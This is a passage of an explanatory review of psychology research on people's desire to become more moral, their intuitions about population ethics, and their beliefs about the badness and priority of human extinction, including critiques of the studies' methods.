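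Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits less relevant to morality, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin controlled for how highly each person scored on a trait to begin with, which suggests it doesn't arise only because people who think they are already honest see little room for improvement.

Leach and Iyer (2023) suggest that the desire to improve competes with the desire to see oneself as good and consistent. Planning to become more honest means admitting to being less honest now. This cannot explain why acquaintances gave similar answers, since their own self-image was not at stake. However, students may well have nominated friends who already thought highly of them. London Business School's *What's in it for me?* reports that people expect other changes to do more for their happiness and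 their goals, a reason that could apply to both groups.

This is compatible with the finding that moral character matters most when people form impressions of others. A student can value honesty above every other trait and still most want to change her anxiety, because it keeps her awake.

In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, Sun, Goodwin, Hanne Watkins and two other colleagues asked 1,818 participants across two studies to describe one change that would make them more moral. Participants most often wanted to be more compassionate, and more of them mentioned doing more good than doing less harm. One hoped to "practice more kindness toward others in daily life", according to WashU's interview with Sun, *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*.

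PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that participants were more motivated to make a change if they expected it to benefit themselves and, to a lesser extent, if they expected it to benefit others. This is striking because people who wanted to look good would have stressed the benefit to others. But the finding is a correlation, so it does not show that self-interest causes people to improve. The researchers also note that they asked about changes people were motivated to make, not changes already under way. People who are already trying to change might give different reasons.

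## How do people value future populations and the survival of humanity?

Goodwin's work on character concerns impressions of people who already exist, while population ethics also covers people who may never be born. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues start with a world of 1.5 billion unhappy people and one billion happy people. Forty years later, it has two billion unhappy people and three billion happy people, and they ask whether the world has improved.

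If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, total well-being rises from minus half a billion to plus one billion, and average well-being rises from −0.2 to +0.2. The world has therefore improved according to both totalism, the view that a population is better the greater its total well-being, and averagism, the view that it is better the higher its average well-being. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would disagree, because half a billion more people are unhappy.

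Totalism and averagism both have implications that many people find unacceptable. Totalism implies that a population of perfectly happy people is worse than a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Averagism implies that if ten people are in agony, adding an eleventh in slightly less agony improves the world.

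Other philosophers hold the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson wrote that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Many who share his view also accept the asymmetry, which says that adding a happy person is neutral but adding an unhappy person is bad, because hardly anyone is neutral about making miserable people. If totalism is right and future lives would be happy, human extinction would be an immense loss because it would prevent all those lives, but if adding happy people is neutral, the absence of those lives would not be a loss in itself.

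### Weighing happiness against suffering

In the first study, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each of whom feels either as if they are falling in love or as if they are being tortured. On average, participants said that about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. Others imagined that each person has both feelings, and said that each person would have to be happy about 75% of the time.

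However, a person could give this answer just because torture feels worse than love feels good. In a later study with 278 people, Caviola and colleagues therefore made both experiences mild and told participants they were equally intense, so that an hour of each would leave someone neutral. The average for the population fell to about 62%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. This suggests that many people weighed happiness and suffering equally, while others wanted considerably more happiness.

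People do not seem to reach these answers by adding up well-being. Another study used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Adding up these values, bliss for 1% of people would outweigh very mild unhappiness for the other 99%, but participants wanted 62% to be blissful. Very mild happiness would outweigh extreme suffering only if more than 99% of people were happy, but participants asked for only 82%. They responded to intensity, but far less than they would have if they were adding up the values.

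The next studies were about adding one person to a world. When the world contained a million people at level zero, participants rated the addition of someone at +100 as an improvement (5.06 on a scale from one to seven, where four meant no change) and the addition of someone at −100 as a change for the worse (3.08). The two averages are about equally far from four. A second study, in which each participant rated either a happy or an unhappy person, found the same symmetry:

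| World before the addition | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion people at level zero | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, then, participants accepted neither the intuition of neutrality nor the asymmetry. The pattern also appeared in the empty world, where there is nobody else to benefit. Caviola makes this point in the post *The psychology of population ethics*, in reply to the objection that participants might have been thinking of the joy a child brings to its parents.

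Caviola and colleagues suggest that people weigh happiness and suffering equally when adding a person, but not when judging a whole population, because they judge a change differently from a final state. Bruers (2025) says that the paper overlooks another explanation, in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, a review for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. According to the extracts that Reinstein published in a summary of the evaluations, Bruers thinks the question's wording may be responsible. The researchers asked participants what percentage of people would have to be happy for a world to be positive overall, but not what percentage would have to be unhappy for it to be negative. Someone might answer 62% to both questions, regarding the worlds in between as neither positive nor negative, and so treat happiness and suffering alike.

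This is a good objection, and asking the question both ways would test it. Until someone does, the 62% figure is weak evidence that people give suffering extra moral weight.

Bruers also has only "weak confidence" in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on the context. There is some evidence for this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), for which Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was only 4.45, on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and 7 meant "definitely better".

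In a pilot study for the 2022 paper, participants said how many happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it. If ten people in that world generally suffered, the median answer was 1,000 happy people. People may require much more happiness to create a world than to call it good.

### Totals or averages?

To separate totalism from averagism, Caviola and colleagues first asked participants to compare two civilizations with the same average happiness, one ten times the size of the other. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, as totalism implies, but they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When the civilizations were unhappy, they always preferred the smaller one, and more strongly as the populations grew.

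The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes from these answers that people care more about preventing a very large unhappy population than about creating a very large happy one. But participants also viewed larger populations less favorably when everyone's life was neutral, so a dislike of crowding may explain part of the pattern. Several participants worried about overpopulation even though the instructions ruled it out. When the researchers adjusted for each person's answers about neutral populations, the difference between happy and unhappy populations shrank only slightly, so crowding probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

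Next, they kept total happiness constant. Participants chose between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40, which both add up to 240,000. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier population, as averagism implies.

In a third study, the larger population had more total happiness but a lower average. Participants preferred 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 people at +100. They were roughly indifferent between the two populations when the larger one was at +70, and preferred the smaller one when the larger was at +50. They still preferred the smaller one when the larger had a billion people at +50, even though its total happiness was 500,000 times as great. So participants would accept a slightly lower average for a much greater total, but not a much lower average.

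The strangest result came from the last study, in which participants compared two civilizations:

| Civilization | People | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at −100 | −100 | −100,000 |
| B | The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at −90 | −95 | −190,000 |

Civilization B contains everyone in A, suffering just as much, and another 1,000 people at −90, which is close to the worst suffering imaginable. Adding the extra people raises the average from −100 to −95 but nearly doubles the total suffering, from 100,000 to 190,000. Participants still tended to think B was better, and they preferred it more strongly when the extra people were at −10.

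Most participants didn't defend this as a principle. When Caviola and colleagues asked them directly, they said that it is bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they are less unhappy than average. Participants may have judged each civilization as a whole without noticing that B had the same unhappy people as A, plus others. Or they may have imagined each civilization as a single life. A life that is half at −100 and half at −90 is better than one spent entirely at −100, but this comparison ignores the number of people.

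In the last two studies, the researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think carefully. Those told to reflect gave more weight to totals. The effect was small, and it was not statistically significant for the unhappy populations alone in the last study. Even after reflection, participants on average preferred B. The studies therefore don't show that careful thought makes people totalists. Caviola and colleagues add that intuition might favor totals when these are easier to see than averages.

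In the study with equal totals, only 47% of participants recognized that the totals were equal, so many may not have understood what they were comparing. In The Unjournal's second review, an anonymous evaluator asked whether such answers express moral intuitions or are "merely random behavior when forced into the utilitarian framework". But random answers would not consistently favor the higher average. Caviola and colleagues also found the same pattern among participants who made all the calculations correctly, so bad arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation.

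The evaluator's objection to the framework itself is harder to answer. In most of the studies, participants had to accept assumptions about the happiness scale or the civilizations, and the researchers excluded those who did not. In the last study, 67 people rejected the assumption that lives below zero are not worth living. They may have believed that an unhappy life can be worth living because of what a person achieves or whom they love. Including everyone who had been excluded did not change the pattern, but this does not fully answer the objection, because people who value achievement or love still could not express this on a scale that measured only happiness. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) still calls the data valuable.

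The abstract also gives the number of participants as 5,776, but the nine samples add up to 4,776 people recruited and 4,191 after exclusions. The preprint by Caviola and colleagues had 4,374 participants, and the 402 recruited for the empty-world study bring the total to 4,776. The abstract's figure is therefore probably a misprint, and it does not affect the results of any individual study.

### Why extinction would be bad

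People seem to value humanity's survival in itself, as well as the total or average happiness of the people who live. In the conference poster by Coleman and colleagues, participants chose between a humanity of one million people at a time for 300,000 years and one of one billion at a time for 300 years. They preferred the longer-lasting humanity, even though the total number of people and the total happiness were the same in both. Totalism and averagism give no reason for this preference.

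However, people may not think of the lost future when they think about extinction. Schubert and colleagues tested this with a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They judged whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first difference involves far more deaths, but only the second includes the loss of humanity's future.

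Of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States said that the second difference was greater. When the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, the figures rose to 50% and 39%. They reached 77% and 67% when people were told that survival would lead to a long future "better than today in every conceivable way". Most people can see the lost future as the worst part of extinction, but they need to be prompted to consider it, and especially how good it could be.

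### How likely is likely enough?

Goodwin's later paper on extinction examines how much people want society to do about it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, published in *Scientific Reports* in February 2026, covers five studies with 2,147 participants, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. In the three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. In one American survey, 92% thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

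The priority people gave to preventing human extinction depended on how researchers asked about it. When asked about extinction alone, 62.7% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction prevention came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes. Its average rank was 5.32, though people disagreed more about where to place it than about any other issue.

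Perhaps people thought extinction was too unlikely to be a top priority. Coleman and colleagues asked participants to put a number on how likely extinction is and on how likely it would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's top priority (the required likelihood).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction risk | 5% | 15% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
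| Required likelihood above own estimate | 71.4% of people | 64.3% of people |

The differences between the countries' medians were not statistically significant. The American estimate is close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The required likelihood of 30% is very high for an event that would kill everyone.

The American figures also conflict with each other. In the same sample, 62.7% said that preventing extinction should be the top priority, but 71.4% gave a figure above their own estimate of the likelihood of extinction when asked how likely it would have to be for prevention to come first. At least a third of the sample must have both said that prevention should come first and implied that extinction was too unlikely to justify this. At least one of their answers was probably not a settled view.

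### Two attempts to change people's priorities

According to expected value theory, one should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 100 lives, so it is better than saving one person for certain. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the destruction of a city of one million. Someone who would treat a 10% risk of the city's destruction as society's top priority should therefore treat a one in 80,000 risk of extinction the same way, even without counting future generations.

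Coleman and colleagues used this comparison in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Then everyone answered the same question about extinction. The city question cut the median required likelihood for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, still far above what expected value theory would suggest. The city question did not significantly change how participants prioritized reducing extinction risk against healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly favor the other issue) to +3 (strongly favor reducing extinction risk), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

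If people set priorities by checking whether extinction is likely enough, lowering the threshold should have led them to give preventing extinction a higher priority. But this test was not very sensitive, because the share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate fell only from 75.1% to 62.7%. If the 12% who made up that drop had each moved a full point towards extinction prevention, the average would have risen by about 0.12. That is close to the 0.10 difference that the researchers found and could not distinguish from chance.

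The other experiment, with 568 Americans, provides stronger evidence. Some participants took a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most could apply the method in practice problems, and the researchers told them to use it in their answers. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among the other participants, but the two groups' priorities were virtually the same (−0.69 and −0.68). If people were only multiplying the likelihood of extinction by how bad it would be, a much lower likelihood should have meant a lower priority. But the course may also have made participants pay more attention to the stakes, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

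Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed, though they also consider that participants couldn't apply the training to extinction, or that people already reason in roughly this way without it. Another reason for caution is that, among participants who received no intervention, the average priority was 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, on the same scale and against the same five issues. The cause is unclear because the samples and the order of the questions differed, but truly fixed priorities should not vary so much from one survey to the next.

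People who rank healthcare above extinction prevention are also not necessarily irrational. Coleman and colleagues use expected value theory as a benchmark, but note that other theories of rational choice exist, some of which allow for more risk aversion. They also did not closely examine whether people prioritize those alive today. Their questions were about extinction in general, with examples including nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced artificial intelligence and an engineered pandemic, and people might respond differently to a single, concrete threat. Even under expected value theory, the case for an action depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks extra spending would barely reduce it could consistently put healthcare first, and the researchers did not ask how large a reduction people thought possible.
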